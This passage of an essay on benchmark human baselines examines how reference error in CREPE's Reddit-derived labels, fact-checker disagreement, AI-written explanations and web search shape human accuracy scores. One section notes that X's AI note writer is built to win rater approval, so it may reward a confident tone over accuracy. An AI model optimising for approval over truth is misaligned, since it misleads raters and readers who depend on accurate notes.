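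*Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier research in which professional fact-checkers and the volunteers agreed far more often than they disagreed. But some of that agreement comes from volunteers relying on fact-checkers' work. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that at least 5% of English-language notes, and 7% of those rated helpful, link to a professional fact-check.

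### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which human volunteers still rate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single system run by X's own Community Notes team wrote 52% of the notes that reached helpful status in June 2026. AI wrote every helpful note on 42% of the posts that had one.

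Raters seem to like these notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the advantage shrank towards both extremes, especially the right. The AI notes reached helpful status less often (13% against 18%), probably because they usually arrived later and gathered fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had a small lead in helpfulness. Raters also marked them as more neutral and better sourced.

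None of this measures truth, and the team's system is built to win approval. It picks posts that are likely to get a successful note, chooses among drafts with a model trained on past ratings, and deletes notes that are rated poorly. The notes it produces will therefore have whatever qualities raters reward, which could be accuracy or a confident tone, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. Wu and colleagues report somewhat reassuring results on posts whose human notes the crowd had found helpful. OpenAI's o3 searched for its own evidence, and 94% of its notes passed the tests of relevance and faithfulness, compared with 75% of the human notes. However, the judge was another OpenAI model and may have favoured similar writing.

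### Fact-checkers and panels of laypeople

Fact-checkers are the usual alternative to a crowd, but they seldom check the same claim, so there are few chances to compare them with each other. *Lost in translation* (2023) estimated that 11.7% of fact-checks in a multilingual collection dealt with a claim that had already been checked. The estimate ranged from 7% to 32% depending on how similar two claims had to be to count as the same.

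Fact-checkers often choose different claims to check. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) describes a dataset in which nine sources had picked out sentences worth checking. Only one sentence in 880 was picked by all nine. This disagreement is about news value and doesn't show whether they would reach different verdicts.

Fact-checkers can also appear to disagree because they use different rating scales. PolitiFact grades statements from "True" to "Pants on Fire", while the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker awards up to four Pinocchios, and there is no exact conversion. Lim, cited in *FACTors* (2025), compared 1,503 fact-checks from the two and found that they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less in the middle of the scale. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and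 Snopes had checked. After allowing for minor differences in rating, they found only one pair of conflicting verdicts.

This very strong agreement probably overstates accuracy. Claims checked by two organisations tend to be widely shared rumours, which are often easy to refute, and the second organisation can read what the first one published. Agreement is lower when professionals rate whole articles on a scale. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar, Pennycook and Rand (2021) asked three fact-checkers to research 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged. The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated at about 0.62 on average, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

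Allen and colleagues also showed the headlines and opening sentences to 1,128 American laypeople. The average rating of a small panel, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, matched the fact-checkers' average as closely as the fact-checkers matched each other. Individual laypeople were much less reliable. Averaging worked because the panellists rated separately and their mistakes partly cancelled out. These conditions are close to what Condorcet's theorem requires and quite unlike those of voting on a visible comment.

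Panels do worse on fresh news. In *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel et al., 2021), laypeople and fact-checkers judged 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. The professional fact-checkers outperformed both simple averages of the laypeople's answers and machine-learning models built on those answers. The best lay results came from people with high political knowledge. This is probably because a layperson can recognise an implausible headline but has little basis for judging a new claim that sounds reasonable and that nobody has investigated yet.

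### How much reference error to expect

None of these studies checked CREPE's labels against the facts, so any figure for their accuracy is a judgment. The evidence on the other kinds of reference is somewhat better.

| Reference | Plausible reference error | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answer on which two people agreed | About 3%, possibly more | Wei and colleagues' estimate for SimpleQA |
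| Clear true-or-false verdict by professional fact-checkers | A few per cent | Rare conflicts between organisations, on mostly easy claims |
| Community note on a well-documented medical topic | 1–6% | The 205 vaccine notes |
| Top-voted ELI5 comment, used to label a question's assumptions | 5–15% | High factual accuracy in expert reviews, plus mistakes that commenters leave uncorrected |

The lower end of the last range assumes that commenters are nearly always right on the main point and rarely overlook a false assumption. The upper end allows for much of the gap between the 26% of questions that CREPE's annotators flagged and the 40% in which experts found misconceptions. The error could be even higher in technology and economics.

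Reference error is low when a question has one checkable answer that was settled before anyone voted, and when several people with relevant knowledge reached that answer independently. Error is also lower when someone has opened the cited sources and when the label depends only on the reference's main point. A single expert is less reliable than the title suggests. Huang and colleagues' specialists misjudged about four in ten of the hidden claims in their own fields, and experts wrote the wrong answers that reviewers later found in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Error is probably highest when the asker's assumption is debatable, the evidence is new, or the voters share a common misconception.

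## What the score measures when people are given the reference

If a top-voted comment is wrong, the gold label drawn from it will often be wrong too. A person who reads the same comment in the with-reference test can still get full marks, because Yu and colleagues made the labels and measured the human score with almost the same procedure.

### The same task twice

| Step | Making the gold label | Measuring the with-reference score |
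|---|---|---|
| What the worker reads | The question and the top comment | The question and the top comment |
| Instruction about the facts | Assume the comment is correct | Assume the comment is correct |
| What the worker decides | Whether the comment rejects an assumption in the question | The same |
| Who decides | Two annotators, and more if they disagree | Two new judgments by recruited workers |
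| What happens to the answer | It helps to set the gold label | It counts as right if it matches the gold label |

Yu and colleagues told annotators not to question whether the comment was correct. On the annotation form, they asked whether the comment was uninformative and added, "Do not assess whether the comment is factually correct." They then asked whether it pointed out a wrong assumption and added, "You should assume the response is always correct." This was sensible for labelling, but it means nobody checked the facts, either when Yu and colleagues made the labels or when they measured the human score.

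Suppose the top commenter on the power-plant question had falsely explained that plants store current in large tanks. The annotators would have found no correction and chosen "none". A later worker who read the same comment would also have chosen "none" and been marked correct despite making the same error.

The with-reference score therefore measures how consistently people read a comment as rejecting an assumption. It is evidence of reliability, not validity, as James's survey of agreement measures uses those terms.

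### Where the missing 15 points go

The two workers scored 85.1 in macro-F1, about 15 points short of perfect. If they flagged about as many false presuppositions as the gold labels contain, they disagreed with those labels on about 11 of every 100 questions, or 21 of the 186 they judged. The disagreement rate is lower than the 15-point gap suggests because macro-F1 gives half its weight to the quarter of questions that have a false presupposition.

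Ordinary disagreement between readers is enough to explain this. In the first round of labelling, two annotators who read the same comment chose the same label 75% of the time. If two people each matched the final label on 85% of questions, and their mismatches were independent, they would agree with each other on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of the questions. By this estimate, a typical annotator would differ from the final label on about 15 questions in 100. The two workers did slightly better, though the difference is within the margin of error.

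Some mismatches may come from how readily a person sees a correction. In the instructions for the qualifying test, Yu and colleagues told workers to expect a wrong assumption in about 30–40% of cases, but only 26% of questions in the finished dataset are labeled as having one. A worker who flagged 35 questions in 100, including all 25 that the gold labels flag, would score only 88.1. A slightly lower threshold for calling something a correction could therefore account for most of the missing points.

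Yu and colleagues didn't sort the errors of people who had the comment by cause, so we can't say how much each cause contributed, but their examples of difficult questions give some idea. One person asked why water forms round bubbles when it boils but six-sided crystals when it freezes, since the molecules are the same "in either state". The commenter replied that steam molecules have much more energy. This corrects the asker only if "the same" referred to the molecules' energy rather than the molecules themselves.

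Other corrections are only implied. Someone asked what uses up the missing 70 gigabytes on a one-terabyte hard disk, and the commenter explained that two units have similar names, one based on multiples of 1,000 and the other on multiples of 1,024. The reader has to infer that no space is missing. In the paper's sample completed form, the question is why flight tracks make big arcs, and the commenter answers that a flat map distorts the shortest path around a round Earth. The form records this as a correction, on the grounds that the tracks only look like arcs, but a reader could just as reasonably conclude that the commenter accepted the arcs and explained them.

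The rest of the mismatches are probably slips. None of these causes has much to do with how well people can tell true claims from false ones.

### Cues in the wording

A reader can often spot a correction without knowing anything about the subject. Yu and colleagues examined 50 correcting comments and found verbal cues in 68% of them. The cues were mostly negations, but they also included words such as "actually" and "rare" and sentences such as "You are mistaken". They didn't count how often the same words appear in comments that correct nothing, so we can't tell from the 68% how well the cues separate correcting comments from the rest.

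Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on CREPE's labels that read only the comments, not the questions. Its performance gives a better idea of what the score measures.

| What the classifier read | Macro-F1, test set |
|---|---|
| Question only | 66.9 |
| Comment only | 68.6 |
| Question and comment | 75.6 |

The comment-only classifier scored about 21 points above random guessing without seeing the question whose assumptions it was supposed to judge. It probably relied on more than negations, because commenters often repeat the assumption they are rejecting ("Light does not 'bounce'"). Still, a classifier can score well by recognising the style of a correction. People given the comment scored well above the best of the three classifiers, so they were doing more than spotting cues. They were also relating the comment to the question, which is reading comprehension.

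### When the comment and the evidence conflict

Yu and colleagues describe two questions on which the comment conflicts with what their search component found on Wikipedia. In one, a person asked why helicopters aren't used to rescue hikers and remove bodies from Mount Everest. The top commenter answered that the air is too thin for helicopters to fly that high. Yu and colleagues note that, according to the retrieved passages, helicopters do rescue people there. The commenter didn't mention this, so the gold label is "none".

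Another person asked how alcohol affects blood sugar in people with diabetes. The top commenter wrote that straight alcohol "doesn't affect me at all" and cited readings from their own glucose monitor. The annotators took this as a correction, so the gold label is "false presupposition". According to Wikipedia, alcohol first raises blood sugar and later tends to lower it. Annotators were supposed to remove questions that relied too much on personal experience, but this one stayed in the dataset.

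| | Helicopters on Everest | Alcohol and blood sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | None | False presupposition |
| Answer of a person who follows the comment | None (marked right) | False presupposition (marked right) |
| Answer of a person who follows Wikipedia | False presupposition (marked wrong) | None (marked wrong) |

The helicopter label is debatable, because the asker may have meant the slopes near the summit, where thin air severely limits helicopters. The alcohol label is false. One patient's readings can't show that alcohol has no effect on people with diabetes in general, and a person who relied on them for medical advice could be harmed. In both cases, a person who accepts the comment scores higher on the benchmark than one who checks it.

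Yu and colleagues found seven conflicts of this kind among 100 errors made by their Wikipedia-based classifier. We can't treat 7% as a rate for the whole dataset, because bad labels are more common among a model's apparent errors than elsewhere. Yu and colleagues don't count the conflicts as labelling errors, since the annotators never saw the Wikipedia passages. This is fair to the annotators, but it means that a false label counts as correct as long as it follows from the comment.

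### The case for the with-reference score

A judge has to work out what the asker took for granted and then decide whether it is true. The best argument for giving people the comment is that it helps with both steps.

The asker's meaning is often unclear from the question alone. One person asked why fanning yourself feels cool when motion generates heat. The commenter wrote, "I assume you mean friction generates heat", and explained that a fan moves air too slowly for that. Readers who upvoted the reply presumably understood the question the same way. Without the reply, a worker might reject a different assumption, or none.

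The comment can also supply knowledge that would take a crowdworker hours to find, longer than most would work on labeling one question. For example, someone asked why scientists in the 1970s expected a new ice age soon. The top commenter replied that they didn't, and reported that between 1965 and 1979 there were 44 papers on global warming and seven on global cooling, all seven of which the commenter named.

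On this view, a score of 85.1 means that the task is feasible. Two people with good evidence could reproduce most of the labels, so the labels aren't arbitrary, and a system that found equally good evidence should be able to do the same. Yu and colleagues reason similarly about their models. Because the classifiers did better with the comment than with Wikipedia passages, they conclude that finding good evidence was a bottleneck.

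The argument is convincing for judging what the asker meant, because only the asker knows that, and a reply that other forum users endorsed is probably the best substitute available. It is weaker for judging the facts, because the comment can be checked against independent sources. The comment helps people judge the facts only when it is true, and the instructions prevented workers from reacting when it was false.

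Yu and colleagues didn't test a version in which workers could reject the comment. Removing the instruction might not have changed the score much, since people often accept a supplied answer without being told to.

### What a supplied answer does to human judgment

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other players. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, under one of five conditions. Some read an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims. Others read ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia by a search system.

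People judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The two kinds of help gave similar accuracy overall, but their results differed when the claims were divided by whether the explanation was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
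| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Some said it looked convincing, especially where it quoted the passages, and others said they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim about where a man died and was buried, then gave details that supported the claim. The readers caught the error by reading carefully, without knowing the facts.

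Adding the passages to the explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 43% when the explanation was wrong, a difference that could be chance, and accuracy stayed below the 54% for passages alone. Showing arguments for both sides improved accuracy when the original explanation was wrong but lowered it by 14 points when the explanation was right.

These figures also show how the choice of gold label can favor people who have the reference. Suppose Si and colleagues had used GPT-3.5's verdicts as the gold labels, as CREPE uses the top comment. People who read GPT-3.5's explanation agreed with its verdict on 87% of the claims it got right and 65% of those it got wrong, so they would have scored about 82%. People with the passages would have scored about 72%. The two groups were almost level when judged against the correct answers, so the ten-point lead would come entirely from scoring people against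 the text that one group had read. Some of the 14-point gap between CREPE's two human scores could have the same cause, though probably less of it, because Reddit's top comments are likely to be right more often than GPT-3.5 was on these claims.

### Newer experiments

People still miss errors when models newer than GPT-3.5 supply the explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had replaced 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, so a perfect checker would accept 70%. One group had the whole article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had only an explanation from a language model.

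| What people saw | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% |
| Explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% |

The last column follows from the other two and the 30% share of wrong answers. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the problem showed up only because Irons and colleagues looked at the wrong answers separately. They had asked the model to justify each answer, but it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong, which gave people some help in spotting errors. People still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

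Unlike those participants, the raters in a larger experiment could look things up, but an AI's verdict still misled them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker and tested different ways of showing its work to people checking sentences written by Google's Gemini. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

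Raters who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right on about 85% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. But on the sentences it had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Showing raters just the search results and quotations from web pages was the only kind of help that improved accuracy on the first set of sentences without reducing it on the second. Those raters scored 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 71.3% and 61.5% for raters without help.

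Raters could still be misled after practice. In a later round, the same pool of raters had become more accurate on their own, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate than having no help.

Explanations don't always increase people's reliance on an AI's wrong answers, at least when the evidence is easy to access. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on eight claims, along with two evidence documents they could open with a click. The AI was wrong on half of the claims. People relied on its wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time when they saw no explanation, 39.5% when they saw an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% when they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences weren't statistically significant.

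Every participant saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment can't show how people would have judged the claims without one. Warren and colleagues also changed the task to draw attention to the AI's reliability. People chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, instead of choosing "true" or "false". Explanations did reduce how much people checked the evidence. They opened all of it 83% of the time without an explanation, but 55–57% of the time with one.

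CREPE's comments are most like the explanations in these experiments. A comment usually gives a conclusion and the reasons for it, and the workers given the reference had no separate evidence to check it against. If they had been free to disagree, they would probably have caught some false comments and accepted many others. In the two experiments where people saw only an explanation, they accepted about 60–65% of the wrong answers. Those answers came from AI and were often hard to check, so the rate for Reddit comments could differ.

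### Checking labels with the evidence or the verdict in view

Researchers often validate a benchmark by asking more people to review its labels. As with a human baseline, the result depends on what the reviewers can see.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, two new annotators rechecked 50 claims using the passages behind the original labels, with 94% agreement. With so few claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The bigger limitation is that the original annotators had already done the searching. They had about nine web pages to consider for each claim and needed to find a passage that settled it. They used only 667 of the 10,011 different pages collected for the dataset. The new annotators received only the chosen passage, so they couldn't see whether another page contradicted it. Choosing a source is a substantial part of the task, at least for AI,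 since the spread between models' scores tripled when they had to pick the page themselves.

Agreement can be even higher, and even less informative, when reviewers see the verdict itself. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split AI-written answers into claims and check each one on the web. Three people then reviewed the model's verdicts on 100 answers. They agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts.

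Cohen's kappa between the reviewer who endorsed 92.1% of verdicts and the other two was close to zero, the level expected by chance. This is mostly because the other two rarely rejected a verdict, and doesn't mean the first reviewer was guessing. One of the other two rejected only 0.3% of verdicts. When two people's rejection rates are 0.3% and 7.9%, kappa can't rise above about 0.07, even if the stricter one rejects every verdict the other rejects.

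The rejection rates are more informative. One reviewer rejected 79 of every 1,000 verdicts, while the other two rejected three and one. Either that reviewer raised many mistaken objections or the others overlooked many errors, and we can't tell which from the percentages. Wu, Lee and colleagues sensibly call the exercise "a limited validation check". A stronger check would have people search for evidence and record their own verdicts before they see the model's.

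## What the score measures when people search the web alone

People who searched the web for themselves scored 70.9 on CREPE, 14 points below people who read the top comment. To find out why, Yu and colleagues sorted 44 of the searchers' errors (answers that differed from the gold label) by cause.

Yu and colleagues report percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Cause of the error | Errors | Share |
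|---|---|---|
| The searcher didn't find the evidence | 5 | 11.4% |
| The searcher made a labelling mistake | 5 | 11.4% |
| The gold label was wrong | 5 | 11.4% |
| The question was ambiguous | 15 | 34.1% |
| People could disagree about whether the correction mattered | 4 | 9.1% |
| Sources on the web conflicted | 10 | 22.7% |

Only the first two causes, which account for 10 of the 44 errors, are clearly the searcher's fault. In five other cases the searcher was right and the gold label was wrong. The remaining 29 are disputes about what the asker meant, whether a small inaccuracy matters, or which source to believe. Because the sample is small, the share of errors that are clearly the searcher's fault (23% here) could be from about 13% to 37% in a larger one.

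People were much better at finding evidence than the model of the time. Yu and colleagues also examined 50 false presuppositions that their Wikipedia-based classifier had missed, and attributed more than four in five of these misses to passages that were off topic, beside the point or too indirect. Only one in nine of the errors made by people who searched came from failing to find evidence.

### Good evidence, wrong label

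One person asked why hydrogen is so common on Earth and helium so rare. A searcher can find a web page explaining that hydrogen gas is very rare on Earth, which would make the question's assumption false. But hydrogen atoms are common because water contains them, and the top commenter answered with that in mind. The right label depends on whether the asker meant the gas or the atoms.

Another person asked why things look darker when wet. A searcher found that some things look darker when dry and concluded that the assumption was false. Yu and colleagues count this as a disagreement about whether the correction matters, because the asker wanted an explanation of a familiar effect and the commenter didn't correct them. But the commenter did know of an exception, and ended the comment with a riddle about it, "What gets darker as it dries", and a jumbled hint that unscrambles to "paint". If the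 commenter had stated this exception plainly at the start, the annotators might well have chosen the other label, as they did when a commenter remarked that some insects live longer than the asker thought.

A third question was why 78% of Americans live paycheque to paycheque. Yu and colleagues cite a 2019 news report that gives 78% and a 2022 report that gives 58%. All the questions in CREPE's development and test sets date from 2019, so the asker's figure matched the news of the time. Someone who looked it up in 2022 could easily reject an assumption that was reasonable when the asker wrote it.

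A more careful searcher could have avoided the error on the paycheque question by checking the date. Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Someone asked when pandas stopped eating meat. The conservation group WWF says pandas sometimes hunt small rodents, while the magazine *Science* reports that they eat nothing but bamboo. A searcher who reads only one of these pages will be confident in an answer that the other contradicts.

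### The score without the disputed questions

The 44 errors may be all the errors the searchers made on their 186 questions. Yu and colleagues don't state this, but it fits the score. A macro-F1 of 70.9 corresponds to about 41 errors if the searchers flagged as many questions as are flagged in the gold labels, and to about 44 if they flagged somewhat more. If so, the searchers' accuracy depends on which of the 44 errors count against them.

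| Errors that count | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 44 | 44 | 76% |
| All except wrong gold labels | 39 | 79% |
| The same, without ambiguity or disputes over what matters | 20 | 89% |
| Only evidence not found and labelling mistakes | 10 | 95% |

The 76% in the first row is only one point above the 75% a person would get by answering "none" every time, so searching looks almost useless by that measure. But the last row suggests that the same people were very good at the task.

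The fairest figure is probably between 89% and 95%, because some of the ten conflicts between sources, like the one over paycheques, came from failing to weigh the evidence. Even that range may be too high, because Yu and colleagues sorted only the errors and didn't check the answers that matched the gold label. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses on ambiguous questions, and others may have repeated a mistake in the comment.

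By the same calculation, people who read the comment made about 21 errors, so removing the comment added about 23 errors. The 15 ambiguous questions probably explain much of the increase, because the comment shows how other forum users understood the question.

### What a search involves

A person with the comment has one short text to read, while a searcher must first guess which assumption to check, and that guess determines the search query. Yu and colleagues give an example in their instructions to annotators, a question about how pi is programmed into calculators. The commenter explains that a calculator needs only the first few digits, so the false assumption is that it stores the whole number. A searcher who hasn't read this could just as easily check whether calculators store pi at all, find that they do, and answer "none".

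Another example in the instructions is the question of why doctors advise against drinking alcohol with antibiotics such as clarithromycin. The commenter says only certain antibiotics react badly with alcohol, and Yu and colleagues treat the question as assuming that all do. A searcher would more naturally look up clarithromycin and might never check that assumption.

The searcher also has to decide when to stop. A page that contradicts the assumption may settle the question, but a page that confirms it is harder to find. Yu and colleagues note that texts usually don't mention whether such background assumptions are correct. A searcher who finds nothing after a few minutes will therefore tend to answer "none", which is often scored as correct because three-quarters of the gold labels are "none".

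Searching is also slow. In *PolQA* (2022), a dataset of questions in Polish, annotators took 75.5 seconds on average to find a relevant passage and 13.6 seconds to check one they were given. The passages they found by searching weren't significantly better.

Labelling time adds substantially to the cost of a large dataset. Yu and colleagues told workers that, with practice, they could finish a batch in less than four minutes. A batch in the main labelling task had ten questions, so four minutes allows 24 seconds for each. At that speed and $13 an hour, two labels for each of CREPE's 8,466 questions would cost about $1,500. If each label took a five-minute search, they would cost about $18,000. These estimates are rough, but they show why benchmark makers prefer a reference to a search.

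Paying people for accuracy doesn't necessarily make them check more carefully. Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, asked people to judge news stories and varied whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy. The bonus didn't make people more likely to consult fact-checking results. People consulted the results less often when they already knew the story or thought it would be easy to judge.

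If CREPE's two searchers behaved the same way, they searched least when an assumption seemed obviously true. That would be a particular weakness on CREPE, because false presuppositions often seem too obvious for the asker to question. Yu and colleagues don't report what they paid the two searchers.

### When searching increases belief in false news

Even a diligent searcher can end up with bad sources. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between November 2019 and November 2021. Participants judged popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers, usually five per article, rated the same articles, and their most common verdict became the label.

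In two of the experiments, one group searched online before judging an article and another group didn't. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows how much searching changed the share of articles people rated as true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Comparison | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
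| 2 | Before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | Before and after, 3–5 months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Before and after, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the first, it raised the share of judgments that a false article was true by 5.7 percentage points. This was a relative rise of 19%, which implies that the share without searching was about 30%. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had judged a false article to be false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to "false".

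Searching also increased belief in true articles, so it mostly made people more trusting, although the increases in the second and fourth experiments weren't statistically significant. Subtracting the increase for false articles from the increase for true ones gives a rough measure of whether people became better at telling them apart. They improved by 1.5 points in the first experiment and 4.3 in the fifth, but got worse by 2 to 5 points in the other three.

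More trust can sometimes help, because people tend to start out too sceptical. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined the results of 67 articles with about 194,000 participants. People could generally tell true news from false, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A search that makes them more trusting can therefore correct some mistakes about true news while adding mistakes about false news. Such a search would raise scores on a benchmark of mostly true claims and lower them on one of mostly false claims.

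#### Search results and search terms

Low-quality search results seem to explain much of the effect on false articles. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results that each person saw. Among people who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news source, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true one. When at least a tenth of the links were unreliable, people who searched believed false articles more often than those who didn't. When the links came only from very reliable news sources, the two groups did not differ.

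Aslett and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't prove cause and effect, because they couldn't randomly assign people to good or bad results. Good search results didn't make people any less likely to believe a false article. By contrast, Si and colleagues' workers became clearly more accurate when they read Wikipedia passages, but they didn't have to find the passages themselves.

Some people found unreliable sources because of the words they searched for. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other queries. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. Of the queries containing "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable source, while none of those containing "famine"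 without "engineered" did.

Someone checking a CREPE question could make the same mistake by pasting it into a search engine. A search for how power plants store current may well bring up pages about energy storage that don't mention the error in the question. The problem is probably milder than with fresh news because many CREPE questions are about settled science, for which reliable pages are easier to find.

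#### How far to trust the result

Doubtful labels may explain part of the effect. The fact-checkers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 for CREPE's annotators in their first round. The search effect was strongest for articles on which the fact-checkers disagreed. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only false articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. The effect was still in the same direction, but it was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments. Like CREPE's searchers, some participants who were marked wrong for believing an article may have had a reasonable case.

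The large effect in the fifth experiment also deserves some caution. Sixty-two percent of the group that had to search dropped out, compared with 20 percent of the other group, mostly because of technical problems with the browser extension. Aslett and colleagues found no important differences between the people who remained in each group, but could compare only the characteristics they had measured.

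The same team ran a sixth experiment with different instructions and found similar effects. An earlier study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (May 2023), found the opposite. Searching the internet after watching misleading videos made people trust the videos less, and the average credibility rating across 104 people fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers already doubted the videos before they searched, which may be why they used the search to confirm their doubts.

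### Searching for answers that are in the documents

Neither CREPE nor the news experiments can fully separate the effects of poor searching from those of doubtful labels. These effects are easier to separate when people search a fixed set of documents for an answer that anyone can recalculate.

*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), a study at the software company Databricks, tested three annotators on a random set of 30 questions about US Treasury Bulletins, an archive of about 89,000 pages of official statistics. The annotators first had the whole archive and a basic keyword search, and later the exact pages they needed. All three had helped write the benchmark, but they didn't answer questions they had written or reviewed.

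Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave the same questions to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the leading models of March 2026. Newer models have since replaced them. The table shows average accuracy and time per question.

| Who answered | Given the right pages | Given the whole archive |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51.1% in 19.2 minutes | 34.6% in 31.4 minutes |
| Agents using the original PDFs | 71.1% in 5.3 minutes | 50.0% in 15.4 minutes |
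| Agents using converted text | 72.2% in 2.1 minutes | 56.7% in 3.5 minutes |

People scored 16.5 points lower and took 12 minutes longer per question when they had to search the archive than when they were given the right pages. The difference is close to CREPE's 14-point gap but easier to interpret, because people given the right pages still had to work out the answer. Those pages contain the evidence but, unlike a CREPE comment, no verdict. Most of the difference probably reflects the difficulty of finding evidence, though people may have done better with the right pages partly because they were seeing the questions a second time.

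Searching still accounted for the smaller share of the errors. People got 49% of the answers wrong even with the right pages, which is three-quarters of the 65% they got wrong with the whole archive. Most often, they chose the number for a similar quantity, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing public debt. They also gave answers in the wrong units and made typing mistakes, such as 0.8525 for 0.88525, which counted as fully wrong because the scoring allowed no numerical error.

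The human scores come from three people and 30 questions, so each average could easily be off by 10 points or more. Databricks has a commercial interest in part of the comparison, because it sells the software that converted the PDFs for the agents in the last row. Even answers that anyone can recalculate can be wrong at first, and Databricks revised some of the questions after outside users suggested changes.

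People did much better in *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about workplace documents. Graduate researchers used the same text-search tool as the AI agents and answered 82.5% of 40 questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for the strongest model. They then followed the reference solutions to all 40 questions and confirmed every answer. That check is weaker than solving the questions afresh, but it suggests that the researchers, not the reference answers, were wrong on the questions they missed (seven, if each question counts once).

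People did better than the agents on *AGORA* and worse on the Treasury questions. The difference probably comes more from the work after the search than from the search itself. The *AGORA* questions need careful reading, comparison between files and arithmetic, while many of the Treasury questions also need statistical calculations with no rounding error. A search-only score measures the whole task, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean people are bad at searching.

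### Evidence, labels and effort in CREPE's score

On the assumption that the 44 errors were the only ones, the searchers' shortfall on CREPE divides as follows:

| Source of the shortfall | Errors | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| The label: wrong gold labels, ambiguity, disputes over what matters | 24 | 13 points |
| Evidence: not found, or conflicting between sources | 15 | 8 points |
| Labelling mistakes | 5 | 3 points |

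More than half of the loss comes from the label. A better searcher couldn't recover most of it, because they can't tell from evidence about hydrogen which kind of hydrogen a stranger had in mind. About a third of the loss comes from finding and weighing evidence, which most readers would expect a search-only score to measure.

Effort has no row of its own because it affects the other two. A hurried worker overlooks evidence, trusts the first source and clicks the wrong box. Lack of effort could explain up to 20 of the 44 errors, or 11 points of accuracy. The share is unknown because Yu and colleagues didn't compare shorter searches with longer ones. More effort might not have helped much. The Treasury annotators spent half an hour on each question and still got most of them wrong. Belief in false articles rose more in Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment, where people had to search to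 be paid, than in any of the others.

But a perfect searcher who avoided all 20 of those errors and made only the 24 that come from the label would have an accuracy of 87% on CREPE. If the errors were split evenly between the two labels, their macro-F1 would be about 83, slightly less than the 85.1 of people who just read the comment.

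## When a human score limits a model's score, and when it does not

People who read the comment have an advantage on CREPE because the labels come from it. The advantage depends on how often the comment is wrong, and for yes/no labels a short formula gives its exact size.

### A formula for reference error

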